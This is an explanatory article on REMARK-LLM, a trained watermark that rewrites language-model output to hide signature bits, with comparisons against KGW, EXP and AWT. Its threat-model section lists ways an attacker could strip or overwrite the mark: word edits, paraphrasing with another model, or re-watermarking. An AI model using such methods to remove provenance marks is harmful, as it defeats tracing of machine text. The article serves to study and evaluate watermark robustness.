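# REMARK-LLM: a trained watermark for text written by language models

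## Text watermarks and the designs REMARK-LLM is measured against

REMARK-LLM is a watermarking system for text written by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It rewrites a finished passage to hide a string of bits in its wording, and a second program recovers the bits from the rewritten text alone. Ruisi Zhang, Shehzeen Samarah Hussain, Paarth Neekhara and Farinaz Koushanfar built it at the University of California, San Diego, and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024.

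*REMARK-LLM* (Zhang, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) is designed for companies that offer a language model over the internet. A customer sends a prompt, the model writes an answer, and the company runs that answer through REMARK-LLM, which rewrites it to carry a signature made of bits. The customer receives only the rewritten version. If the text later turns up in a student's essay or in spam, the company reads the bits out of it and compares them with the ones it put in. A match is evidence that the text came from its model. The researchers also expect teachers to check homework this way and social media platforms to label machine-written posts. Since the company keeps the reading program to itself, teachers and platforms would have to go through the company.

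Text has less room for a watermark than an image does. Zhang and colleagues note that a small image of 256 by 256 pixels has over 65,000 places for a mark, whereas GPT-4 could produce at most about 8,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) when they wrote. Most answers are far shorter, and REMARK-LLM works on segments of 80 tokens, or around sixty English words. Words are also harder to change safely than pixels. Replacing "shall" with "may" can change what a contract requires, while nobody notices a pixel that is one shade darker.

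A watermark needs places where several words would do about equally well, and some passages have almost none. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Barack", which is nearly always followed by "Obama". A stock line of program code is just as predictable. The usual measure of how much choice a passage leaves is entropy, which is high where many continuations are plausible and low where one dominates.

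### What a watermark carries, and when it goes in

A zero-bit watermark shows only whether the mark is present. That is enough for a teacher who wants to know whether a machine wrote an essay. A multi-bit watermark like REMARK-LLM also carries a readable string, such as a user number, so a provider can find out which customer received the text. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible signatures, so four bits give 16 and twenty give about a million.

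Watermarks also differ in when they are added. Some systems add the mark during generation by altering how the model chooses each token, so no unmarked version of the answer ever exists. A post-hoc watermark is added by rewriting a finished text. This requires no access to the inside of the model that wrote the text, and it works on human writing too. However, the marked version should be faithful to the original, a requirement that doesn't arise when the mark is added during generation.

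The oldest post-hoc systems follow hand-written rules, swapping synonyms or rearranging sentences. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversary can find these fixed patterns by analysing word frequencies or syntax, and then undo them. They use one such system, CATER, as a baseline. It chooses words so that overall word frequencies barely change, while frequencies in particular contexts change a lot. The other baselines are KGW and EXP, which mark text during generation, and AWT, which learns to rewrite text.

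### KGW: counting green tokens

KGW takes its name from the initials of its first authors, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and Wen. It is a token-biasing watermark, meaning that it favours a secret and constantly changing part of the vocabulary. At every position in the text the procedure is the same:

1. Feed a secret key and the preceding token or tokens into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
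2. Use the output to split the vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ.
3. Add a fixed bonus δ to the model's raw score for every green token, then turn the scores into probabilities as usual.
4. Draw the next token from those probabilities, and start again with a new list.

The bonus mostly affects the output where several tokens are plausible. With δ = 2, the odds of any green token against any red one rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the green tokens together had a 50% probability before the bonus, they have 88% after it. But a red token that had a 99% probability still has 93%, even if every other token is green. "Obama" is therefore nearly always chosen, whether it is green or red.

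Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that forbids red tokens. It is easier to analyse but damages predictable text, because "Obama" is sometimes forbidden after "Barack". Zhang and colleagues write as though KGW used this rule, but their experiments used the soft rule, which gives green tokens a bonus.

Detection does not require the language model. Anyone with the key can rebuild the green list at each position, check whether the token there is on it, and count. A writer who knows nothing of the lists hits green at about the rate γ, so the detector asks how far the count exceeds that:

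$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

G is the number of green tokens, T the number of tokens in the text and γ the green share. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count, so z is the surplus in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which an unmarked text passes by chance about three times in 100,000. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) still treats the formula as the standard green-list score.

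For one REMARK-LLM segment, with T = 80 and γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens by chance is 40, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.47. Reaching z = 4 requires a surplus of 17.9, so at least 58 of the 80 tokens (72.5%) must be green. The required share falls as texts get longer. At 16 tokens, all of them would have to be green, while at 640 tokens, the longer length in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 371 (58%) are enough.

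In practice the bonus usually produces enough green tokens to pass the detection threshold by a wide margin. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, and 98.4% of them passed the threshold of z = 4. Most of those that failed were low-entropy text, typically memorised passages or filled-in templates such as a list of match times, where the bonus had little effect on which tokens the model chose.

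If only the preceding token determines the list, an outsider who collects enough output can work out parts of the lists by counting which tokens tend to follow which. A longer window of preceding tokens makes this impractical but also makes the mark more fragile. With a window of five, changing one token scrambles the lists at the next five positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a window of two or three for the basic scheme.

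*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) classes KGW as a zero-bit scheme, meaning that its watermark carries no message. A z-score of 10 is stronger evidence of the watermark than a z-score of 4, but neither identifies a particular customer.

EXP, the other baseline that marks during generation, does not change the model's probabilities. A language model normally draws each token using random numbers, and EXP replaces those with numbers derived from a key. A detector with the key can then test whether the words fit those numbers. SynthID-Text, the text watermark in large-scale use today, is of this general kind. It uses a key and the preceding tokens to choose among words the model might have picked anyway. Google DeepMind (2024) brought it to the Gemini app, and Claude now carries a version of it, as Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains. Claude's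 version contains nothing that identifies a user, so it could not be used to trace a text to a customer. OpenAI has since begun marking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union with a system called textGrain, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*.

### AWT: learning where to hide the bits

The Adversarial Watermarking Transformer (AWT) is the direct ancestor of REMARK-LLM. It learns how to hide the bits instead of following handwritten rules. In *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2020) trained two neural networks together. One takes a text and a binary message and produces a slightly altered text, and the other tries to recover the message. The first network learns which words to change and where without seeing examples of good substitutions. It is trained to keep the message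 readable and the text close to the original, and adversarial training also pushes it to make marked text hard to tell from unmarked text.

Zhang and colleagues evaluate this kind of system with three measures. The watermark extraction rate (WER) is the percentage of signature bits extracted correctly; random guessing would score 50%. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's internal representations of their words, so a good synonym lowers the score only slightly. BLEU-4, borrowed from machine translation, measures how many four-word sequences the two texts share, so it drops with any rewording, good or bad. Both similarity scores approach 1 for identical texts.

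The three measures give consistent results for AWT. Zhang and colleagues trained AWT on HC3, a collection of ChatGPT's answers to questions from sites such as Quora and Stack Overflow, and tested it on 80-token segments from the same collection.

| Signature length | AWT's extraction rate | BERTScore | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 96.3% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 8 bits | 74.1% | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 16 bits | 50.0% | not given | not given |

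AWT's high BLEU-4 scores are consistent with a system that replaces an occasional word and keeps the sentence structure. Making so few changes limits how many bits it can carry. AWT misreads about one bit in 27 with 4-bit signatures and about one in four with 8-bit signatures, and at 16 bits it does no better than guessing. The extraction rate measures individual bits, but a single wrong bit changes one user's number into another's. If errors were independent, AWT would recover the whole signature about 86% of the time at 4 bits and about 9% at 8 bits.

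Even AWT's 4-bit extraction rate depends on how closely the text resembles its training data. The rate fell to 83.8% when Zhang and colleagues gave the same trained model research abstracts that ChatGPT had reworded. A version trained on Wikipedia articles reached 97.0% on other Wikipedia articles but only 71.4% on abstracts by human researchers. These measurements come from the developers of a competing system, though both systems were trained on the same texts.

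Four bits per segment can tell only 16 customers apart, and they are weak evidence that a text carries any mark. Suppose the watermark reader returns random bits on ordinary text, which would fit the 50% extraction rate that Zhang and colleagues report for unmarked text. Then one unmarked segment in 16 will match any given 4-bit signature perfectly. For false alarms as rare as KGW's at z = 4, about fifteen bits would all have to match, which takes four segments, or 320 tokens. KGW can reach the same confidence within a single segment. A learned watermark that fits more bits into 80 tokens can tell more customers apart and gives stronger evidence of a mark, which explains why Zhang and colleagues made capacity their first target.

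KGW has no bits to extract, so its extraction rate measures something different. Zhang and colleagues counted a KGW text as a success if its z-score exceeded 4, which makes the rate in their tables the share of texts in which the detector found the mark. This rate is the same in the 4-, 8- and 16-bit columns (99.43% on HC3). The rate expected by chance also differs, because a learned system gets about half the bits right on an unmarked text, while such a text almost never passes KGW's threshold of z = 4.

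### The adversary

The threat model, which lists what an attacker can and cannot do, assumes the attacker is an ordinary customer. This person can send prompts to the service and read the answers, but has neither the trained watermarking networks nor the original, unmarked answers. An attacker who had the network that reads the signature could keep changing words, checking after each change, until the signature disappeared. If the attacker had the unmarked answers, they could publish those instead.

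Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker wants to keep the text usable, so they exclude attacks that ruin its meaning or quality, such as replacing half the words at random. They consider four attacks. The attacker may try to detect the watermark, using statistics or a trained classifier. He may delete, add or substitute words at random. He may have another language model, such as the freely available T5, rephrase the whole passage. Or he may run the text through a second watermarking system, perhaps another copy of REMARK-LLM, to try to overwrite the first signature.

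The usual measure of detection under attack is AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen watermarked text a higher score than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUC summarises performance over every threshold, it does not show how many watermarked texts a provider would catch at a threshold strict enough to justify accusing anyone.

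## How a signature is written into a text and read back

REMARK-LLM has two networks, a writer that rewords the text and a reader that recovers the signature. For example, the company might want an 80-token passage from a ChatGPT answer about investing to carry the 8-bit signature 10110010.

The writer is T5, a language model from Google that turns one text into another. T5's first half, the encoder, converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its context. A linear layer, which only computes weighted sums, converts the signature's eight bits into another vector. The writer rescales this vector to match the token vectors and adds it to each of them. All 80 positions therefore receive the whole signature, and training determines which of them get different words. AWT, as Abdelnabi and Fritz describe it, combines the message with a single vector that averages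 the whole text.

T5's second half, the decoder, turns these vectors into a probability for each of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, at every position. Suppose the original passage mentions factors that can "hinder" an investment. With one signature, the decoder might give "hinder" a probability of 60%, "impact" 30% and "affect" 10%. With another, "impact" might be the most probable.

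The linear layer has one input per bit, so a network trained for 8-bit signatures cannot write 16-bit ones. A company has to choose its signature length before training.

### Why choosing a word blocks training

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error. The training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In REMARK-LLM, errors made by the network that reads the signature are also used to train the network that writes it, so the gradients have to pass back through the step where a word is chosen.

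That choice has no useful gradient. If the system always takes the most probable word, raising "hinder" from 60% to 60.1% doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. At the point where "impact" overtakes "hinder", the output jumps and the gradient does not exist. In both cases, the gradient can't be used to adjust the writer in response to the reader's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues get round this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced for any network that has to choose among categories. It starts from an exact way of drawing a random word: add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each word's probability, and take the word with the highest total. "Hinder" then wins 60% of the time, just as it should. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the last step, taking the highest,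 with a smooth formula:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Here π is a word's probability, g its random number and τ the temperature. The result, y, is the word's share in a blend of the whole vocabulary. During training the reader receives this blend instead of a single word. Because the blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, gradients can flow back through it to the writer.

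The temperature sets how close the blend comes to a real choice. With the random numbers left out, the example works out as follows:

| Temperature | "hinder" | "impact" | "affect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

Jang and colleagues explain that at low temperatures the blend is nearly a single word, but the gradients vary greatly from one draw to the next. Higher temperatures make the gradients steadier, but the blend no longer resembles a choice of one word. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.3.

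If the blend is too soft, the reader recovers fewer bits in actual use, when it receives real words instead of blends. With 8-bit signatures, it recovered 91.2% of the bits at a temperature of 0.1, 93.5% at 0.3, and only 85.4% at 0.5. The similarity scores hardly changed, so the higher temperature lost bits without any real benefit. AWT avoids this mismatch by giving its reader real words even in training and using the smooth formula only to calculate the gradients.

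### The reader and the two losses

The reader first uses a linear layer to turn the blend at each position into a vector. A small transformer, the type of network that language models are built from, then processes all 80 vectors together and outputs eight numbers, one per bit. A number near 1 stands for a 1, and a number near 0 stands for a 0. This transformer has three layers, while each half of the writer has twelve. The reader never receives the original text. It is trained from scratch, whereas T5 has already been trained.

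Training minimises two quantities, or losses. The first, which Zhang and colleagues call the semantic loss, is the cross-entropy between the original tokens and the writer's probabilities:

$$L_S = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|} \log S_i(T_i)$$

|T| is the number of tokens, and S_i(T_i) is the probability that the writer gives to the original token at position i. If "hinder" gets 60%, that position contributes 0.51 to the sum. At 10% it would contribute 2.3.

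The semantic loss rewards only the exact original word and doesn't measure how close a substitute is in meaning. Moving probability from "hinder" to "impact" therefore raises the loss as much as moving it to "banana". Abdelnabi and Fritz gave AWT separate losses for meaning and fluency in addition to its adversarial training, but REMARK-LLM has none of these. Its substitutes are plausible mainly because T5 already gives high probability to words that fit the context.

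In each pass through the data, the training program masks a random half of the input tokens, and the writer has to fill the gaps from the surrounding words, which is largely what T5 was originally trained to do. Where "hinder" is hidden, several words fit about equally well, and the writer can choose the one that helps the reader recover the signature without increasing the loss much. Without masking, T5 could learn to copy its input. Zhang and colleagues introduced the mask to prevent overfitting, and they say it also makes the rewording more varied.

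The second loss measures how badly the reader recovers the bits:

$$L_M = 0.7\sum_{i=1}^{|M|} |M_i - M'_i| + 0.3\sum_{i=1}^{|M|} |M_i - M^{t}_i|$$

M is the signature, and |M| is its length in bits. M′ is what the reader returns from the clean output, and Mᵗ is what it returns from a damaged copy. If a bit is 1 and the reader returns 0.9, the error is 0.1. To make the damaged copy, the training program replaces tokens in 33% of cases, deletes tokens in 33% and adds tokens in 34%. It never paraphrases the text, so any resistance to paraphrase has to carry over from training on these smaller edits.

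The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, w₁L_S + w₂L_M. The two losses conflict. A writer that copied the text perfectly would bring the first loss to zero, but the wording would be the same for every signature, so the reader could do no better than chance.

The published accounts give different weights. The main text of the paper sets both to 0.5, while the appendix sets both to 1. The conference slides by Zhang and colleagues show a plain sum, which matches the appendix, and the README for their code doesn't list the weights. The discrepancy probably matters little, because the two weights are equal in every version and AdamW, the training algorithm they used, scales its steps to the size of recent gradients, so doubling the whole loss barely changes the result.

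The signature's length affects this balance more. As the formulas are written, the first loss, for the wording, is averaged over tokens, while the second, for the signature, is summed over bits. At equal weights, the signature loss therefore counts about twice as much relative to the wording loss for a 16-bit signature as for an 8-bit one.

### What the settings trade away

Zhang and colleagues varied the main settings one at a time. They trained each version on HC3 with 8-bit signatures and tested it on research abstracts that ChatGPT had reworded. The default version uses T5-base, weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and 50% masking. The system also masks tokens when it marks a finished text, and the table shows that setting separately.

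| Version | Extraction rate | BERTScore | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93.5% | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 30% masked in training | 90.0% | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 70% masked in training | 95.0% | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 30% masked when marking | 91.7% | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 70% masked when marking | 96.2% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Loss weights 0.7 for text, 0.3 for bits | 91.8% | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Loss weights 0.3 for text, 0.7 for bits | 94.8% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
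| T5-small | 91.6% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| T5-large | 93.8% | 0.91 | 0.32 |

Masking and the loss weights both trade similarity to the original text for readable bits. Masking 70% in training and shifting the loss weights towards the bits give almost the same extraction rate, about 95%, but shifting the weights gives a higher BLEU-4 (0.25 compared with 0.17) and a higher BERTScore. For a company that would rather lose some bits than similarity, masking only 30% when marking is the best option in the table. This preserves much more of the original wording than shifting the weights towards the text, and as many bits can be read back. It also requires no retraining, so the company could choose the level for each text.

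Replacing T5-small with the larger T5-base raises the extraction rate by 1.9 percentage points and improves both similarity scores. Going from T5-base to T5-large adds another 0.24 points to the extraction rate, which could easily be chance, since the 2,000 test abstracts carry 16,000 bits and sampling error alone is about 0.2 points for each version.

These abstracts are also used in the main results to test REMARK-LLM on a kind of text it was not trained on. The 8-bit result there is the default row of this table. Zhang and colleagues thus compared settings on the same texts that later served as the unseen test, which makes that result somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small, since they chose middle values rather than the settings with the highest extraction rates.

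### Choosing the final wording

After training, the writer still produces probabilities, and the company needs a text. Taking the most probable token at each position ignores how the words fit together and makes for incoherent sentences. Zhang and colleagues use beam search instead, a standard method that builds several versions of a text in parallel. It extends each version by one token at a time and keeps only the most probable ones. Their procedure runs five rounds of it:

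1. Hide a random half of the original tokens and run the writer with the signature to get the probabilities.
2. Add Gumbel noise to the probabilities. The temperature is 1 in the first two rounds, 1.5 in the next two and 2 in the last, to make the candidates more varied.
3. Run beam search with a width of five, which gives five complete candidate texts.
4. Run the reader on each candidate and count the bits that match the signature.
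5. Keep the candidate with the most matching bits, unless an earlier round produced one that was at least as good.

The customer receives whichever of these 25 candidates has the highest number of correct bits. The procedure does not compare a candidate's meaning with that of the original. Beam search favours probable wording, which helps with fluency, but a candidate with eight correct bits and a distorted sentence is chosen over a faithful one with seven.

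With eight bits there are only nine possible scores, so ties must be common, and the method keeps the first candidate to reach the top score. Picking the tied candidate closest to the original instead would improve the text without losing any bits. In one published example with all eight bits intact, "financial investments" became "stocks investing", and "refer to" became the ungrammatical "refer for".

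AWT can also choose among many candidates, but it chooses by text quality. When Abdelnabi and Fritz picked the most fluent of 30 versions, the text moved closer to the original and the share of correct bits fell from 97% to about 85%. REMARK-LLM instead chooses the candidate whose signature can be extracted most accurately, which raises its extraction rate.

### From matching bits to evidence

To check a suspicious text, the company runs the reader on it and counts how many of the |M| bits match the signature. The score has the same form as KGW's, but it counts matching bits instead of green tokens, and half the bits should match by chance:

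$$z = \frac{N - |M|/2}{\sqrt{|M|}/2}$$

N is the number of matching bits. For the 80-token passage, even matching all eight bits gives only z = 4/1.41 = 2.83. An unmarked text would match all eight by chance once in 256 times, which is far too often to justify an accusation. Matching all the bits of a sixteen-bit signature gives z = 4.

REMARK-LLM therefore needs longer texts for strong evidence. It divides them into 80-token segments and marks each one separately, so 640 tokens can carry 64 bits. An unmarked text would match 32 of these bits on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so z reaches 4 at 48 matches. The detector presumably has to divide the text in the same places as the encoder did. Copying a passage from the middle of an answer could shift the boundaries, and each segment the detector reads would then mix the bits of two original segments.

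If r is the share of bits that match, the formula simplifies to z = (2r − 1)√|M|. As long as r stays the same, the evidence grows with the square root of the signature's length. Zhang and colleagues report an average z of 7.12 for 64 bits, equivalent to about 60.5 correct bits. They also give 25.2 for a text at GPT-4's limit of 8,200 tokens, which is roughly what the square-root rule predicts from the 640-token result.

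The z-score approximates the distribution of the number of matches with a bell curve. The exact binomial calculation, which Abdelnabi and Fritz used for AWT, gives nearly the same answer here. It puts the chance that an unmarked text matches at least 48 of 64 bits at about four in 100,000, compared with three in 100,000 for the bell curve.

Both calculations assume that the company draws its signatures at random and tests a text against only one of them. To find out which customer received a text, it has to compare the text with every customer's signature, and each comparison adds a chance of a false match. With 1,000 customers and a threshold of 48 bits, an unmarked text would match someone about 4% of the time. Raising the threshold to 52 bits (z = 5) would cut this to about 0.02%, and a typical marked text would still pass easily.

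If the reader tends to return similar bits for all ordinary texts, most false matches would involve the few customers whose signatures resemble those bits. An average extraction rate of 50% on unmarked text does not rule this out, because averaging over random signatures gives 50% whatever bits the reader returns. Before accusing a customer, a company would need to run the reader on many unmarked texts and count how often the output matches that customer's signature.

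### Time and memory

Zhang and colleagues added 8-bit signatures to 100 texts of 80 tokens each and measured the average time per text and the peak memory on the graphics processor.

| System | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| REMARK-LLM | 1.21 s | 5.83 GB |
| AWT | 1.14 s | 2.72 GB |
| KGW | 2.36 s | 12.21 GB |
| EXP | 17.50 s | 12.21 GB |

The time for REMARK-LLM and AWT covers the whole rewriting, while the time for KGW and EXP is only what watermarking adds to generating the text. KGW and EXP both ran on OPT-2.7B, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute KGW's extra time, about 30 milliseconds per token, to splitting the vocabulary again at every token. This figure depends heavily on how efficiently the program does the splitting.

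The memory figures are not comparable because KGW's 12.21 GB includes the language model, while REMARK-LLM's 5.83 GB is in addition to it. The model, OPT-2.7B, takes up almost 11 GB at standard 32-bit precision. A company has to run its language model whether or not it marks the output, so KGW itself adds little memory. Zhang and colleagues are right that KGW's figure grows with the size of the language model while REMARK-LLM's stays the same, but the company would need that extra memory anyway.

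Post-hoc marking also delays the answer. Chatbots normally display words as the model produces them, and KGW marks each token as it is generated, so it still allows this. REMARK-LLM can't start marking a segment until it is complete, so customers would receive their answers in blocks of about sixty words, each at least a second late.

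## How many bits fit, and what happens to the meaning

Zhang and colleagues tested REMARK-LLM on four collections of English text. Besides HC3, they used WikiText-2, which contains paragraphs from articles that Wikipedia's editors rate highly. The other two collections each contain 10,000 research abstracts. Human researchers wrote the abstracts in one, and the other contains the same abstracts reworded by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model.

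The researchers trained one version of the system on 19,440 HC3 texts and another on 44,800 Wikipedia texts. The HC3 version watermarked unseen HC3 answers and the reworded abstracts, while the Wikipedia version watermarked unseen Wikipedia paragraphs and the human abstracts. Neither version had trained on abstracts, so those rows of the table show results on an unfamiliar kind of text. They trained and tested AWT the same way. The figures are extraction rates for 80-token segments.

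| Test texts | REMARK-LLM, 4 bits | AWT, 4 bits | REMARK-LLM, 8 bits | AWT, 8 bits | REMARK-LLM, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 97.0% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| Reworded abstracts | 97.0% | 83.8% | 93.5% | 62.3% | 73.8% |
| Wikipedia | 97.2% | 97.0% | 89.6% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Human abstracts | 96.9% | 71.4% | 88.9% | 63.8% | 75.8% |

With 16 bits, AWT scored 50% on all four collections.

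Zhang and colleagues claim that REMARK-LLM fits twice as many bits into the same text as earlier work. On HC3 this is about right, since REMARK-LLM reads 8 bits almost as reliably as AWT reads 4. Information theory allows a more exact comparison between signatures of different lengths. If errors are independent and equally likely for zeros and ones, a signature of |M| bits with extraction rate r carries this much usable information:

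$$C = |M|\left(1 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2(1-r)\right)$$

A signature carries its full number of bits at r = 100% and no information at 50%. By this formula, REMARK-LLM's 8-bit signature carries 5.9 bits of information on HC3, 1.9 times the 3.1 bits in AWT's 4-bit signature. The advantage is much smaller on Wikipedia (4.1 and 3.2 bits) and far larger on the human abstracts (4.0 and 0.5), where AWT nearly fails. Sixteen bits are too many for REMARK-LLM as well, since its 16-bit signature carries only 2.6 bits of information on HC3, less than its 4-bit one.

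Putting 64 bits into a text of 640 tokens gives one bit per ten tokens, the same density as 8 bits per segment. The extraction rate on HC3 is also the same, at 95.6%, compared with 68.4% for AWT. This shows that the method extends to longer texts without losing accuracy.

### Recovering a whole signature

A company that wants to identify a customer needs the whole signature. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bit accuracy, another name for the extraction rate, from message accuracy, the share of texts whose whole message is recovered correctly. Zhang and colleagues report only bit accuracy, but it gives a rough estimate of message accuracy. If errors are independent, at a bit accuracy of 95.6% about 70% of 8-bit signatures would be recovered in full, and about 6% of 64-bit ones.

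More signatures would be recovered intact if the errors clustered in a few difficult segments. In the extreme case, the watermark reader would recover every bit in most segments and return random bits for the rest. About 91% of 8-bit signatures and 48% of 64-bit ones would then be intact. Both rates are still too low for a company to rely on the recovered bits as a customer number.

One remedy, which Abdelnabi and Fritz propose for AWT, is for the provider to keep a list of the signatures it has issued and match the recovered bits to the closest one. With 64 bits, about 61 should match the right customer's signature. Among a million customers, the chance that any wrong signature matches 56 or more is about 0.03%.

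The other remedy is an error-correcting code, which uses some of the bits for redundancy. A standard 63-bit code (a BCH code) carries a 30-bit number and corrects up to six errors. At REMARK-LLM's error rate, about 98% of texts would have six errors or fewer, again assuming errors are independent. Thirty bits are enough to give a billion customers their own numbers, so a text of this length has ample room for a user number, though the usable capacity is about half of what is advertised.

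Gloaguen and colleagues also object that researchers usually measure bit accuracy only on texts that carry a mark. A reader returns bits for any text, including the unmarked ones that make up most of what a provider would check. Zhang and colleagues ran their reader on unmarked texts from all four collections, but the average match of 49.9% to 50.1% doesn't show how often the reader would falsely match a text to a particular customer. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest check bits as one way to detect whether a text carries a message. With 16 check bits, a random string would pass about once in 65,000 times, but only 48 of the 64 bits would be left for the message.

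More recent systems try to fit more bits into the same length of text. Gloaguen and colleagues compared their own watermark with eight others, using signatures of up to 64 bits in answers of 250 to 350 tokens. The 64-bit signatures are about twice as dense as REMARK-LLM's, but these systems mark text during generation, so they have no original wording to preserve.

### The effect of choosing among 25 candidates

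All of REMARK-LLM's extraction rates are for the candidate text, out of 25, whose signature was read most accurately. This selection would lift the rate above 50% even if the networks had learned nothing. If the reader returned random bits, each candidate would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching a 4-bit signature perfectly, and the chance of at least one perfect match among 25 would be 1 − (15/16)²⁵, or 80%. In nearly all other cases, the best candidate would have three correct bits, so the average rate would be 95%.

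The table gives the same calculation for all three lengths. Its last column assumes only five independent candidates, one for each round of beam search.

| Signature length | Reported rate on HC3 | Best of 25 random results | Best of 5 random results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 97.0% | 95% | 78% |
| 8 bits | 95.6% | 83% | 70% |
| 16 bits | 73.5% | 74% | 64% |

Real candidates resemble one another, especially the five from a single round, which often differ in only a few words. The reader will tend to extract similar bits from them, so the effect of selection is smaller than the figures for 25 candidates suggest. Zhang and colleagues don't report the extraction rate without selection, which would show how large the effect is.

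The 8-bit result is well above what selection alone could produce, so the networks have clearly learned to write and read a signature. The 4-bit and 16-bit results are much weaker evidence of this. A company should still expect the reported rates, because it would use the selection step too, and in unedited text a bit that matches by luck counts as much as any other.

Selection makes the comparison with AWT less even, because REMARK-LLM apparently had 25 attempts at each text and AWT had one. Zhang and colleagues describe no selection step for AWT, and its 97.04% on Wikipedia is identical to the rate Abdelnabi and Fritz measured with a single sample per text. Keeping the most accurately decoded of 25 AWT samples would raise its rate too, so part of the gap at 8 bits may come from selection rather than from the networks.

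### Unfamiliar texts

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that moving to abstracts lowered REMARK-LLM's 4-bit rate by less than half a percentage point, while AWT's fell sharply. The 8-bit signatures are a better test, because selection alone could bring a 4-bit rate close to 95%. REMARK-LLM kept its advantage with 8 bits, losing 2.1 points on the reworded abstracts and 0.7 on the human ones, while AWT lost 11.8 and 14.4. A likely reason is that T5 had already learned from a large and varied body of text, whereas AWT was trained from scratch.

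In the 640-token tests, the version trained on HC3 marked text from all four collections and recovered between 94.5% and 95.6% of the bits in 64-bit signatures. On Wikipedia text it recovered 94.5%, while the version trained on Wikipedia had recovered 89.6% at the same density. But the HC3-trained version also changed the text more, with a BERTScore of 0.85 compared with 0.89 and a BLEU-4 of 0.16 compared with 0.23.

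Zhang and colleagues then had three open models answer 2,000 instructions from the public Alpaca collection, and marked the answers with 64 bits per 640 tokens. The extraction rate was 93.4% for OPT-2.7B, 93.7% for OpenOrca-7B and 91.2% for LLaMA-2-7B. They conclude that REMARK-LLM works regardless of which model wrote the text. That seems fair for English answers in ordinary prose, which is also what HC3 contains. They leave program code and medical text to future work. On news articles, Xu, Jia and colleagues measured only 76.6% for REMARK-LLM with 4 bits and 69.5% with 8 (*Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, 2024).

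### What the similarity scores measure

The extra bits come at the cost of more rewording. These are the scores for 8-bit signatures in 80-token segments:

| Test texts | REMARK-LLM, BERTScore | AWT, BERTScore | REMARK-LLM, BLEU-4 | AWT, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Reworded abstracts | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Wikipedia | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Human abstracts | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

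BLEU-4 roughly indicates how many words change. If the changes fall evenly across the text, a score of 0.45 means REMARK-LLM replaces between a fifth and a quarter of the words. The estimate depends on whether the score counts only four-word sequences or, as is usual, averages in shorter ones. On the human abstracts, REMARK-LLM replaces between a third and a half of the words. AWT's score of 0.84 on HC3 corresponds to replacing about one word in twenty.

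*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) shows that BLEU can give the worse of two rewordings a higher score. For the sentence "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with the original. The REMARK-LLM researchers treat any BLEU-4 above 0.15 as a sign of a coherent text, a threshold they take from earlier work on machine translation. But a score of 0.2 could come from a good paraphrase or a garbled one. A translation may also score low simply because it uses different words from the reference, whereas REMARK-LLM starts from the text its output is compared with.

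BERTScore, which does credit good substitutes, pairs each token with the one in the other text whose vector is most similar. For an original of k tokens, one half of the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_j \; x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j$$

where x is a token's vector in the original, x̂ is one in the rewritten text, and the product is 1 for identical vectors. The other half starts from the rewritten text, and BERTScore combines the two.

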